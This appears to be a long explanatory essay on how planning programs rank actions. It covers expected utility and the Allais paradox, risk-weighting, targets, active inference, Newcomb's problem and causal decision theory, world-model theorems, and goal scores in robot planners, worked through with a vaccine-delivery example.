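Most people take the certain million in the first choice and the riskier option in the second. But within each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever option a person picks. The two choices are identical on the other tickets, so independence requires picking the safer option in both or the riskier option in both.

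No utilities fit the common pattern of choices. Taking the certain $1 million means that 0.11 · u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 · u($5 million) + 0.01 · u($0), and taking the riskier option in the second choice means that the first quantity is smaller.

The main defense of expected utility is that the table describes the results too coarsely. Someone who draws ticket 1 after turning down a guaranteed million gets nothing and also regrets the choice. In the second choice they would probably have got nothing anyway, so there is less to regret. If "$0 with regret" and "$0" are different results with different utilities, the common pattern no longer conflicts with independence.

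Critics of this reply worry that it makes the theory empty, since anyone can excuse any pattern of choices by splitting the results finely enough. Schwarz accepts that any behaviour can fit the model and thinks it should, because one can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way. John Broome proposed counting two results as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also objected that splitting results more finely can commit a person to preferences about impossible things, such as "$0 with regret at refusing a certain million" in a lottery where nobody offered a certain million.

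For the depot, the reply works when the extra feature matters to the depot. If the clinic's staff would be angrier about a lost load when a safe road was open, their anger belongs in the description of the result. Adding it after a choice, only to make that choice look consistent, would give the program no guidance for the next delivery.

Other theorists keep the results as they are and change the averaging. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, each step up in utility from the worst result is weighted by r(p) instead of p, where p is the chance of getting a result at least that good. If r(p) = p² and the three prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the safe option in the first choice scores 1 and the risky one scores 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. In the second choice, the safer option scores 0.11² = 0.0121 and the riskier one scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. These scores favour the safe option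 in the first choice and the riskier one in the second, which is the common pattern. Ordinary expected utility with the same numbers favours the riskier option both times.

In the courier example, the same rule gives the back road 0.7 + 0.6² × 0.3 = 0.808, waiting 0.70 and the motorway 0.8² = 0.64. The back road stays first, but waiting moves ahead of the motorway because the rule puts more weight on the worst case. The back road would beat waiting whatever the utility of lateness, because an action with better chances at every step still scores higher.

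The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons for wanting a rule like this. Expected utility can explain caution about money or goods only by assuming that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. One person might prefer one cup of coffee to a coin toss between none and two because a second cup would make her ill. Expected utility has to treat her the same as someone who enjoys every cup equally but makes the same choice to guarantee a minimum.

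Maximizing expected utility also implies that people who are mildly cautious about small bets must be absurdly cautious about larger ones. Suppose that, however rich she is, someone rejects an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. Matthew Rabin proved that, if she maximizes expected utility, she must also reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. Risk-weighting has problems too, because people who follow it may turn down free information or make a plan and then want to abandon it halfway through. The Allais choices show that many people don't maximize expected utility over money, but they don't show whether a planning program should.

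### The chance of reaching a target

A program can avoid measuring utilities by choosing the action most likely to reach the goal. With the noon test, this rule wrongly put the motorway first, but it can be right when only success matters. Wellman and Doyle cite chess, where the appropriate utility for a mid-game position is the probability of winning, ignoring draws.

The rule becomes far more flexible if the target is uncertain. Suppose the depot doesn't know when the clinic's nurse will go home. There is a 0.3 chance that she leaves soon after noon and a 0.7 chance that she stays long enough to receive a delivery an hour late. An on-time delivery always meets the target, a late one meets it with probability 0.7, and a lost one never does. The motorway's chance of success is 0.8, and the back road's is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88.

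These are exactly the expected utilities from the first table, and this is no accident. Castagnoli and Li Calzi proved that, under von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, one can read expected utility as the probability of doing at least as well as an uncertain benchmark. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, proved the corresponding result for Savage's axioms. The translation is

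u(x) = P(x meets the target T)

Ranking actions by expected utility can be equivalent to ranking them by their chance of meeting an uncertain target, because a utility function that rises from 0 to 1 as results improve has the same mathematical form as a cumulative probability distribution. An observer therefore can't tell from someone's choices alone which of the two they are maximizing.

Bordley and LiCalzi think targets are easier to work with, because people need only judge probabilities and don't have to understand utility scales. The translation also suggests explanations for attitudes to risk. Someone whose utility for money flattens as the sums grow acts as if low targets were the most likely, so the first few dollars matter most. If the target is probably close to a person's present wealth, their utility curve is S-shaped, and they are cautious about gains but take risks to avoid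 losses. Psychologists have found this pattern in many experiments.

The meaning of the benchmark is less clear. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that it could be the value of walking away from the decision, a threshold that the person is unsure about, or a standard of what someone in their position can fairly expect, but they admit that none of these fully convinces them. The nurse's departure is a real event that the depot could keep records of. If the clinic were open all day and the depot simply disliked lateness, the 0.7 would be the probability of an imaginary event, and calling it a probability wouldn't make it easier to estimate.

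The equivalence also requires the target to be independent of the action's result. Suppose storms come on 40% of days and make the back-road van late on exactly those days. The nurse still leaves early on 30% of days, all of them stormy, so she is gone on three out of four days when the van is late. The back road succeeds on the 60% of days that are clear and the 10% when the van is late but she is still there, for a total of 0.70, so the motorway ranks first at 0.80. A program that gave lateness a fixed utility of 0.7 would still calculate 0.88 for the back road and choose it.

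Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of two investments that pay the same nominal return, one when inflation is high and the other when it is low. They suggest setting a separate target for each state of the world and then combining the chances of meeting those targets. In *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006) treat expected utility as the special case of benchmarking in which actions and benchmark are independent.

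LiCalzi explains the Allais choices by targets that shift with the options, instead of by distorted probabilities. For instance, a person offered a guaranteed million might count anything less as failure, whereas a person who will probably get nothing either way might as well aim for five million.

### Goals as preferred distributions

A goal can also be a probability distribution over results. The depot's goal might be for deliveries to arrive on time with probability 0.70, arrive an hour late with probability 0.25 and never arrive with probability 0.05. The program then ranks actions higher the closer their predicted distributions are to the goal distribution.

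Active inference, a theory of perception and action that began in neuroscience, uses goals of this kind. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If Q(x) is the predicted probability of result x and C(x) is the preferred probability, the divergence is

D(Q ‖ C) = Σₓ Q(x) · ln(Q(x) / C(x))

The KL divergence is zero when the predicted and preferred distributions match exactly and positive otherwise. For the back road it is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.70) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.25), or about 0.096. The motorway scores 0.384, largely because its 0.2 chance of losing the vaccine is four times the preferred probability. Waiting scores 1.386. Lower is better, so the ranking is unchanged: back road, motorway, waiting.

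A helicopter that is certain to arrive on time would have a divergence of ln(1/0.70), or 0.357, so it would rank below the back road. Yet it dominates every other action in the example, and expected utility would rank it first under any utilities that respect the order of results. Pure matching penalizes the helicopter because its chance of arriving on time exceeds the depot's target of 70%. An action with a 5% chance of losing the vaccine could get a perfect score if its other probabilities also matched the target.

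*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) expresses the divergence as the expected value of −ln C(x) minus the entropy of the predictions. The value of −ln C(x) is higher for less preferred results, and the entropy measures how spread out the predictions are.

| Action | Expected cost | Entropy | Divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helicopter | 0.357 | 0 | 0.357 |
| Back road | 0.769 | 0.673 | 0.096 |
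| Motorway | 0.884 | 0.500 | 0.384 |
| Waiting | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |

The helicopter ranks first by expected utility alone, with ln C(x) as the utility. If this utility is rescaled so that arriving on time is worth 1 and never arriving is worth 0, the preferred probabilities make arriving late worth about 0.61. The formula ranks the back road above the helicopter only because it gives the back road credit for being unpredictable.

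Active inference doesn't rank actions by divergence alone. Its full score is the expected free energy, which *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) describes as the divergence, called risk, plus a term called ambiguity:

G(a) = D(Q ‖ C) + expected ambiguity

Ambiguity is the uncertainty an agent would still have about what it will observe even if it knew the true state of the world. Suppose the depot's log for the back road is broken and shows "on time" or "late" at random. This adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the back road's score, raising it to 0.789, so the helicopter ranks first if its own log works. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) studies an environment where the same term leads an agent towards food locations, where it can best resolve its uncertainty about the hidden state.

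But if the depot always finds out exactly what happened, ambiguity is zero for every action and the penalty on the helicopter remains. The same score can be written as expected cost minus expected information gain. With perfect records, the information gained from taking the back road equals the entropy of its outcome, 0.673, because the depot doesn't know beforehand whether the van will be late. The depot learns nothing from the helicopter's arrival. In the full formula, the credit for unpredictability is therefore a reward for learning.

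That makes sense if the depot will use the road again and can learn something that improves later choices. It makes much less sense for a single delivery, because there are no later choices to improve.

Defenders of active inference have several answers. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) presents matching as a form of risk aversion, since the divergence rises steeply when an action makes a disfavoured result likely. This explains the motorway's poor score but not the helicopter's, because the helicopter has no chance of a disfavoured result.

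A stronger answer is that expected utility is a special case of expected free energy. According to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), removing the value of information leaves expected utility. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) also describes Bayesian decision theory, which maximizes expected utility, as a special case. Removing the value of information ranks the helicopter first again, but it does so by dropping the term that had changed the ranking.

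The depot can also sharpen its preferences. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* notes that a sufficiently sharp target outweighs the entropy and recovers expected utility. Squaring the three preferred probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives about 0.883, 0.113 and 0.005. The helicopter then scores 0.125 and the back road 0.275, so the helicopter, which is certain to succeed, ranks first. However, the probabilities no longer describe how often the depot wants each result to occur. They now represent utilities, and the depot has to choose them with the entropy term in mind.

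The same work gives a reason to keep the entropy. Spreading predictions out can guard against overconfidence and against errors in the world model, since a helicopter that seems certain to succeed might not be. But a program could account for that doubt by lowering the helicopter's probability of success, and the doubt doesn't make a success that really is certain any worse.

Expected free energy also has more than one formula. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) compares versions that measure risk over observations with versions that measure it over states, and shows that, under one assumption, the state version is an upper bound on the other. It then claims that minimizing the bound also minimizes the expected free energy, but the action with the lowest bound may not have the lowest expected free energy. For example, one action could have a bound of 1.0 and a true value of 0.9,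 while another has a bound of 1.1 and a true value of 0.5.

### Goal-models

Ngo (2026), in *On Goal-Models*, treats a goal as a model but does not adopt a formula for the mismatch. A goal-model is the same kind of thing as a world model, except that it represents how an agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls a utility function "global but shallow" because it can score almost any state of the world, usually from simple features. He calls a goal-model "local but deep". For example, an architect may have a detailed idea of how the parts of a great cathedral should fit together without being able to score every possible cathedral, or to trade an X% chance of one for a Y% chance of another.

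The architect can still work towards the ideal by repeatedly correcting whatever departs from it, as a rocket corrects its course towards a target. Ngo thinks this works best close to the goal. A school student who wants to run a large company is too far from that goal to rely on corrections, and first has to choose among plans by how likely each is to succeed. The depot faces a similar choice before the van leaves. It can't use a detailed picture of a perfect delivery to decide whether a 0.4 chance of being late is worse than a 0.2 chance of losing the vaccine. Ngo calls the idea inchoate, and so far it has no rule for comparisons like this one.

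A reader's comment on the post describes a related working system, the decision transformer, which learns to predict sequences of events that include an agent's actions. To choose an action with it, one assumes that the agent eventually succeeds and asks which action the agent probably took. The system needs no utility function and takes little compute to run, but it doesn't reliably pick the action most likely to bring success. Suppose the depot's records show the van taking the back road on 90% of days and the motorway on 10%, with the usual chances of arriving on time. On-time deliveries by the back road then make up 54% of all days, and those by the motorway 8%. Given an on-time delivery, there is an 87% chance that the van took the back road, although the motorway is more likely to get the vaccine there by noon.

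## Does a prediction have to say what an action causes?

The formula for expected utility weights each result by its probability "if" the program takes a given action, and that "if" can be read in two ways. It can refer to the probability of a late delivery given that the van takes the back road, which treats the route as evidence and takes into account everything it indicates. It can also refer to the probability that the delivery would be late if the depot sent the van by the back road, which takes into account only what that decision would change.

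The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference between evidence and causation with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the next one will too, but the first toss has no influence on the next. An action can likewise be evidence for a result without helping to cause it.

### Two formulas

Evidential decision theory, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey, uses ordinary conditional probability:

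V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s), where P(s | a) = P(s and a) / P(a)

Here s is a possible state of the world, and u(a, s) is the utility of taking action a in that state. V measures how welcome the news would be that the agent will take action a.

Causal decision theory uses the probability of a conditional instead:

U(a) = Σₛ P(a > s) · u(a, s)

The expression a > s means "if I did a, s would hold". Robert Stalnaker suggested the formula in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Gibbard and Harper (1981) developed it in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. In their view, a rational person weighing a major decision asks, for each action, what would happen if she performed it.

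Such conditionals don't always have a clear truth value. If nobody tosses a coin, it may be neither true that it would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails. The philosopher James Joyce therefore replaces P(a > s) with a "probability image". He computes it by moving the probability of each possible world in which the person doesn't do a to nearby worlds in which she does, guided by what the action would change. Conditional probability instead discards the worlds in which she doesn't do a and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

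### Newcomb's problem

In 1969, Robert Nozick published a case in which the two formulas disagree, and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. A person can take an opaque box, or take both the opaque box and a transparent one that contains $1,000. A predictor has already guessed what she will do. If the predictor guessed that she would take only the opaque box, it contains $1,000,000. Otherwise it is empty. She knows all this, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

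Counting each dollar as one unit of utility, the evidential values are:

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

For the causal values, let q be her probability that the opaque box is full. Her choice can't change what is in it, so q is the same for both actions:

U(one box) = 1,000,000q

U(both boxes) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever q is. The evidential formula favors taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the formulas can conflict even if the predictor is far from perfect.

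The best argument for taking one box is that people who do so average $990,000, while those who take both average $11,000, and anyone facing the choice knows this in advance. If the aim is to get money, it seems odd to recommend taking both boxes when people who do so nearly always get less.

The best argument for taking both boxes is that the million dollars is already in the closed box or it isn't, so a friend who could see inside would advise taking both, whatever she saw. Defenders of causal decision theory accept that one-boxers do better, but say that the predictor rewards irrationality and that each one-boxer with a million dollars could have had $1,001,000 by taking both.

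Causal decision theory can also recommend becoming the kind of person who takes one box, if there is time before the prediction, because that would influence what the predictor does. The theory still recommends taking both boxes once the prediction has been made. One-boxers find it hard to accept both recommendations together, while two-boxers see two decisions with different consequences.

The conditional "if I took one box, it would be full" can be read in more than one way, so its wording doesn't settle whether a prediction has to say what an action causes. *Two-boxing is irrational* points out that English speakers sometimes reason backwards in time. Someone who always sleeps eight hours can truly say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. Read this way, the conditional about the box is probably true. The paper grants that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate a different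 reading, but stipulating what conditionals mean can't show that people should base their choices on them.

Nozick remarked that nearly everyone finds the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that they split almost evenly on which answer is right. According to *Newcomb's problem* on Kris Yotam's wiki, 39.0% of professional philosophers in a 2020 survey chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

Some philosophers think that the evidential formula, applied properly, also favors taking both boxes. Ellery Eells argued that the person's beliefs and desires cause her choice and are also the basis for the prediction. If she knows them, her choice gives her no further evidence about whether the box is full. In symbols, P(full | C and one box) = P(full | C), where C is the common cause. Philosophers call this the tickle defense, after the inner feeling that is supposed to tell her about C. The defense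 fails if she doesn't know her own motives well enough, or if the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions.

Two-boxers can't ignore the effects of an action. In the encyclopedia's example, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. Arguing that an action is better in either case works only when the action has no influence on which case holds.

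### Learning from records

This problem can arise without a predictor, whenever a system learns from records of what other people did. Suppose the courier program's figures for the back road (60% on time, 40% an hour late) come from drivers who took it only on dry days. On wet days, vans on that road are on time 30% of the time and otherwise an hour late, so it scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79 instead of 0.88. If the motorway's 0.80 holds in the wet, the motorway should rank first, but the program still uses 0.88 and picks the back road.

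The world model describes its records correctly. It gives the chance of arriving on time when drivers chose the back road, but the depot needs the chance of arriving on time if it sends the van that way today.

An action can even look better in the records when it is worse in every kind of weather. Suppose half of all days are wet, the drivers always took the motorway on wet days, and the motorway would be worth 0.95 on dry days.

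| | Back road | Motorway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dry day | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Wet day | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Average in the records | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Average if the depot used this road every day | 0.835 | 0.875 |

The motorway is better on both dry and wet days, but the back road ranks first in the records. Taking the back road is a sign that it is dry, but doesn't make it dry. Newcomb's problem is similar, because the action with the better evidential value is a sign of good conditions that it doesn't cause.

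Statisticians call the weather a confounder here, because it influences both the drivers' choice and the result. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, use the standard notation do(a) for an outside intervention that sets the action to a. If the weather w is the only common cause, the two probabilities are:

P(x | a) = Σ_w P(w | a) · P(x | a, w)

P(x | do(a)) = Σ_w P(w) · P(x | a, w)

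The only difference is the weight on each kind of weather. In the records, dry days have a weight of 1 for the back road, but the depot would use that road equally often on dry and wet days.

Evidential decision theory doesn't require this mistake. If the program knows that it is raining, it can condition on the rain as well as on the road, and both formulas then use P(x | a, wet). This is the tickle defense, except that the program observes rain rather than a feeling. Even if it can't detect rain, the program may know that its choices don't depend on the weather and so aren't evidence about it. The error comes from treating the program's choice as if a driver had made it.

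If the records contain no wet days on the back road, the depot can't use them to estimate P(x | back road, wet), even if it knows about the rain. Another ten years of the same records wouldn't help. The depot would have to send the van that way in the rain a few times, or learn from some other source how rain affects the road. More generally, Richens and Everitt cite a theorem that observations alone are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. Records in which two things occur together usually fit either direction of causation.

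### Does adapting to change require a causal model?

A system might still avoid making predictions by learning good responses directly. The depot's table of routes involves no predictions, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behavior could emerge without explicit representations, because the world is its own best model. Richens and Everitt point out that a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby shows only that there is an optimal controller whose action is a fixed function of the system's state, and that this function could be trivial. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that every good controller of a system must contain a model of it, though people often cite it as proof.

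Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result for decisions in a causal Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a probability distribution given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision. An experimenter changes the environment through "local interventions", which fix or shift a variable without regard to the others, or through random mixtures of such changes. The agent is told what has changed but can't retrain. They show that, for almost all such tasks, the agent's optimal choices under all these changes determine the causal diagram and the probabilities of every variable that influences utility.

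The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose the motorway is worth 0.80 in any weather, and an observer knows this and knows that the back road is worth 0.88 in the dry. She doesn't know its value v in the wet. She sets the chance of rain to different levels, tells the program each time, and finds that it switches to the motorway when the chance of rain passes 8/9. At that point the two roads must be equally good:

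0.88 × 1/9 + v × 8/9 = 0.80

This gives v = 0.79, so the van must arrive on time 30% of the time when it rains. The observer has learned how rain affects the road just by watching which road the program chooses.

Agents that aren't optimal reveal an approximate causal model. Its errors grow in proportion to the agent's regret when the regret is small, and it may leave out weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find choices with low regret.

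The theorem makes the strong assumption that the agent can cope with local interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer interventions to reveal only part of the model. The theorem also assumes that the best choice depends on the state of the environment, and "almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects the spread of utility but not its average.

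The theorem also excludes actions that affect utility by changing the environment. It covers choosing a road if the weather and traffic are the same whichever road the van takes, but it doesn't cover fetching a key to open a gate. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

A causal model can still be hard to get. If the training data don't determine the causal relations, the theorem implies that no training method can guarantee good choices under all the changes. For example, a program that has only the drivers' dry-day records can't be guaranteed to choose well when it rains.

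### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what an agent must know to achieve many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent sees the state perfectly and doesn't randomize. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and the agent's chance of achieving it is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

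Richens and colleagues recover the probabilities by giving the agent bets. Suppose an action leads to a certain state with probability 0.6. The agent must try the action ten times, but first it commits itself either to "at most k successes" or to "more than k". An optimal agent bets on more than k when k is 5 or lower and on at most k when k is 6 or higher. The switch shows that the probability is about 0.6. For a true probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

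√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The bound shrinks as n grows, even for agents that fail often, but it shrinks slowly. With P = 0.6, n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the estimate could be off by about 0.10, and reducing this to 0.01 would take goals with more than 5,300 subgoals. The agent also doesn't need to know much about rare events, because the error can be large compared with P when P is small.

The result depends on goals that take many steps to reach. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next step, even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a system choosing one road for one delivery needs a world model.

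They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Two later papers relax the assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) allows agents to randomize and requires them to do well only on average over the bets. This requirement limits how often an agent can pick the wrong side of a bet only if one side is clearly better. If the two sides have chances of 0.9 and 0.1 of winning, an agent that gives up at most 5% of the best possible chance can pick the wrong side at most about 5.6% of the time, but if the chances are 0.51 and 0.49, it could pick the wrong side every time and give up less than 4%.

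*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize and see the state imperfectly, as long as δ is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin for every bet could have a δ of one half and reveal nothing. The extension defines goals by the true state, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. It also ignores speed, so wandering at random is as good as any other way of carrying out the bets. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if time mattered.

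In all these results, "contains a world model" means that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues stress that this doesn't show the agent uses the model to plan. A system that ranks its actions by predicted results could satisfy the theorem, and so could a vast table of stored responses.

The recovered model is also only partly causal. Nayebi shows that it approximates the effects of each action, provided that choosing an action in the environment amounts to intervening. It doesn't have to represent how features of the same state affect one another. Suppose wet roads and slow traffic always appear together in the depot's reports. While this pattern lasts, the program can plan deliveries without knowing whether wet roads slow the traffic, but it would need to know this to plan deliveries after the council drains the road.

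## How do planning programs compare a predicted result with a goal?

The courier program has only three actions, so it can score them all. A robot arm can move in too many ways to list, so its planning program has to search for good actions as well as rank them. The robot's goal may be a photograph instead of a set of utilities. The program predicts the result of each action it tries and gives that result a goal score, a number for how well the result fits the goal.

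### One planning cycle

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes planning as a repeated cycle. The program proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the sequence of states that would follow (a rollout). A cost module scores the rollout, and the program looks for another sequence of actions with a lower cost. Once it has found a good one, it carries out only the first action or the first few, observes what happened and starts again. Control engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, since the 1950s, but learning the world model from data is newer.

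Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied the method to a robot arm. They first trained an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a large array of numbers, on more than a million hours of video. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The predictor takes the encoded camera image, the arm's position and a possible action, and returns the encoding of the next image. The complete system is called V-JEPA 2-AC, and its user states the goal by supplying a picture. The goal score is

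E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

Here z is the encoding of the current image, s is the arm's position, P is the predicted encoding after T actions, and z_g is the encoding of the goal picture. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two arrays, so a lower score is better.

V-JEPA 2-AC uses the cross-entropy method to search for actions with a low score. The program draws action sequences at random from bell curves, scores them, keeps the few with the lowest scores, and moves and narrows the curves to fit those. After several rounds, it uses the means of the final curves as its plan. Suppose an arm has to move 6 cm to the right and the first five sampled moves are −8, −1, 2, 5 and 9 cm, which would leave it 14, 7, 4, 1 and 3 cm from the goal. The program keeps the best two, 5 and 9, so the next curve has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2. If the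 next samples are 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10, it keeps 6 and 7, and the mean moves to 6.5.

V-JEPA 2-AC drew 800 samples in each of ten rounds and took 16 seconds to choose an action. A planner that used Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes with a tenth as many samples. A common shortcut, described in *RoboJEPA* (2026), is to start each new search from the previous plan, shifted forward by the steps already taken. LeCun also suggests training a fast policy to copy the planner's choices. A policy is a rule that goes straight from a situation to an action, so the program would have something like the depot's table.

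Replanning can make up for a poor first step. In one test, the correct movement was about 10 cm, but the goal score was lowest at about 5 cm. The direction was right, so a program that takes a new observation after the first step can cover the remaining distance with another. In three tests of this kind, the arm got within 4 cm of its goal each time.

V-JEPA 2-AC predicts one rollout for each action sequence, without any probabilities. If the courier program predicted only the most likely result, it would ignore the 0.2 chance of losing the vaccine and score the motorway and the back road equally, because a van on either road will probably arrive on time. For this reason, LeCun wants world models to predict several possible futures, but he says that representing the uncertainty is still a central problem.

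The program also needs a rule for turning a rollout into one number. V-JEPA 2-AC scores only the last predicted state. LeCun adds up the scores of all the predicted states, which favors reaching the goal early. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) uses only the state closest to the goal, so a van that reaches the clinic and then drives past it gets full credit.

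### Four kinds of goal score

If someone has written the goal as a formula, and the world model predicts the quantities in it, the program can calculate the score. The courier's utilities work this way, and a planner built on TabWM can too. *Relational Learning as World Modeling* (Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) describes TabWM, a world model for databases that receives records of earlier actions in a system and predicts which database entries a new action would change. The planner applies those changes, predicts the next action's effects, and compares sequences of actions by their return, the total reward they earn. With three-step plans, considering 64 candidate sequences instead of 16 improved the return of the chosen sequence in 30 of 40 test systems.

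A formula misleads when it leaves out something that matters. In one of Zhang and Kasneci's examples, expediting an order uses up the remaining stock and delays a second order that isn't named in the action. A score based only on the first order's delivery date would rank expediting too high, even if the world model predicted both dates perfectly.

When a program measures **distance to a goal picture**, the user doesn't have to write a formula. Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC, which plans this way, in two laboratories without training it on the tasks or in either laboratory. It reached a target position in every trial, grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and moved a cup to a new place in 80%. Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements, moved the cup in 15%. The samples were small, with ten trials per task in each laboratory.

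For the tasks that involved moving an object, the experimenters supplied three pictures: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The program worked towards the first picture for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four. The experimenters had therefore divided the task into stages, so the program only had to plan within each stage.

A picture also doesn't specify which of its features matter. Alrasheed and colleagues ran one planner with a picture of the finished task from the same episode, and it succeeded 52% of the time. With a picture from another episode, in which the objects could be in different positions, success fell to 32%. In *BridgeV2W* (2026), which uses a similar score, a robot grasped a cup but put it down the wrong way up or at the wrong angle. The paper attributes these errors to the search, because turning the gripper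 around several axes gives the cross-entropy method many more possibilities to cover.

Better predictions won't necessarily fix an inaccurate distance score. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) recalculates the score from the actual camera images after each movement, which removes prediction error. For some of the models it compares, even this score tracked the arm's true distance from the goal less closely than Slot-JEPA's own score did.

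Distance can also be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose the clinic is 30 km north of the depot, the motorway junction is 5 km south, and a farm track runs 4 km north and stops at a river. A program that looks ten minutes ahead and scores the remaining distance predicts 26 km for the farm track and 35 km for the motorway, so it sends the van to the river. The van is then stuck at a local minimum, where every way out first takes it further from the clinic.

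Scoring each predicted result by the remaining driving time would avoid this. If the drive from the junction takes 25 minutes, the van at the river needs 45: ten to get back to the depot, ten to reach the junction and 25 on the motorway. A program can learn to estimate this time from past journeys. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) trains the encoder so that the distance between two encoded states matches a learned estimate of how hard it is to get from one state to the other. The planner can then still minimize distance, because the encoded river bank would be far from the encoded clinic.

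One simpler method in the same work trains the encoder to place successive states exactly 1 apart. States n steps apart are then at most n apart in the encoding, but they could be much closer, just as a winding road can end near where it began. A second method counteracts this by pushing randomly paired states apart, but it doesn't make the distance equal to the number of steps.

A learned estimate can also be wrong in situations that its training journeys didn't cover, such as the first day of roadworks. Learning doesn't always help, either. Alrasheed and colleagues trained several scoring networks on expert demonstrations and found that using them to score results controlled the robot no better than using plain distance.

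The remaining option is to have a language model judge the predicted results. In Zhang, Huang and Du's *World Action Planner* (2026), a vision-language model, which accepts images and text, reads a description of the task and proposes a movement. A world model generates a video of what would happen. The vision-language model inspects the video and corrects obvious mistakes in the movement, for example by raising the gripper if it is about to hit the rim of a basket. The planner then generates videos for a grid of similar movements, and the vision-language model ranks them. To compare positions for a grasp, the system continues each video through the grasp, because it's hard to tell from the starting position alone which one will work.

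This needs only a written task and a judge that recognizes success when it appears in the video. The judge's mistakes go straight into the ranking, however. Zhang and colleagues bound how much worse the chosen action can be than the best one:

Q(a\*) − Q(â) ≲ h · N^(−1/d) + [ε_proposal − g − h]₊ + ε_eval + ε_model + ε_rank

Q is the true value of an action, a\* is the best action and â is the chosen one. N is the number of candidates in the final comparison, and d is the number of dimensions the search covers. g is how far the correction stage can move the proposal, and h is how far the final search can move it. The bracket counts as zero when those two stages can reach the best action from the proposal. The last three terms are the errors in correcting the plan, predicting its results and ranking the candidates.

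Only the first term depends on N, the number of candidates. Halving that term requires eight times as many candidates in three dimensions and 128 times as many in seven, so the system searches over a few target positions instead of every joint movement. Adding candidates does not reduce the judge's ranking error. The bound separates the sources of possible loss but does not show that any of the errors is small.

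### How far ahead does a distance score work?

Alrasheed and colleagues measured how far away a goal can be before a distance score stops ranking actions well. They took five encoders, trained a predictor for each, and tested them on simulated robot tasks such as opening a drawer. At several points in a successful expert demonstration, they compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random sequences. For each sequence, the world model predicted five steps ahead, and the score was the smallest distance between any predicted state and a target state from later in the demonstration. They called the ranking reliable if, on average, no more than 10% of the random sequences scored better than the expert's.

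The ranking was reliable for targets up to ten steps away with two of the encoders and up to five with the other three. The tasks took the expert 16 to 53 steps, typically about 33. With V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of the encoder in V-JEPA 2-AC, 5% of random action sequences ranked above the expert's for targets ten steps away, and 33% for targets twenty steps away. When the task was to close a drawer, 75% ranked above the expert's at twenty steps, a clear case of ranking reversal, in which worse actions rank above better ones.

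To test whether poor predictions were the cause, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned world model with the simulator itself, which predicts every result exactly, and scored the true positions of the robot's hand and the objects. The planner then carried out the tasks with a target that stayed a fixed number of steps ahead.

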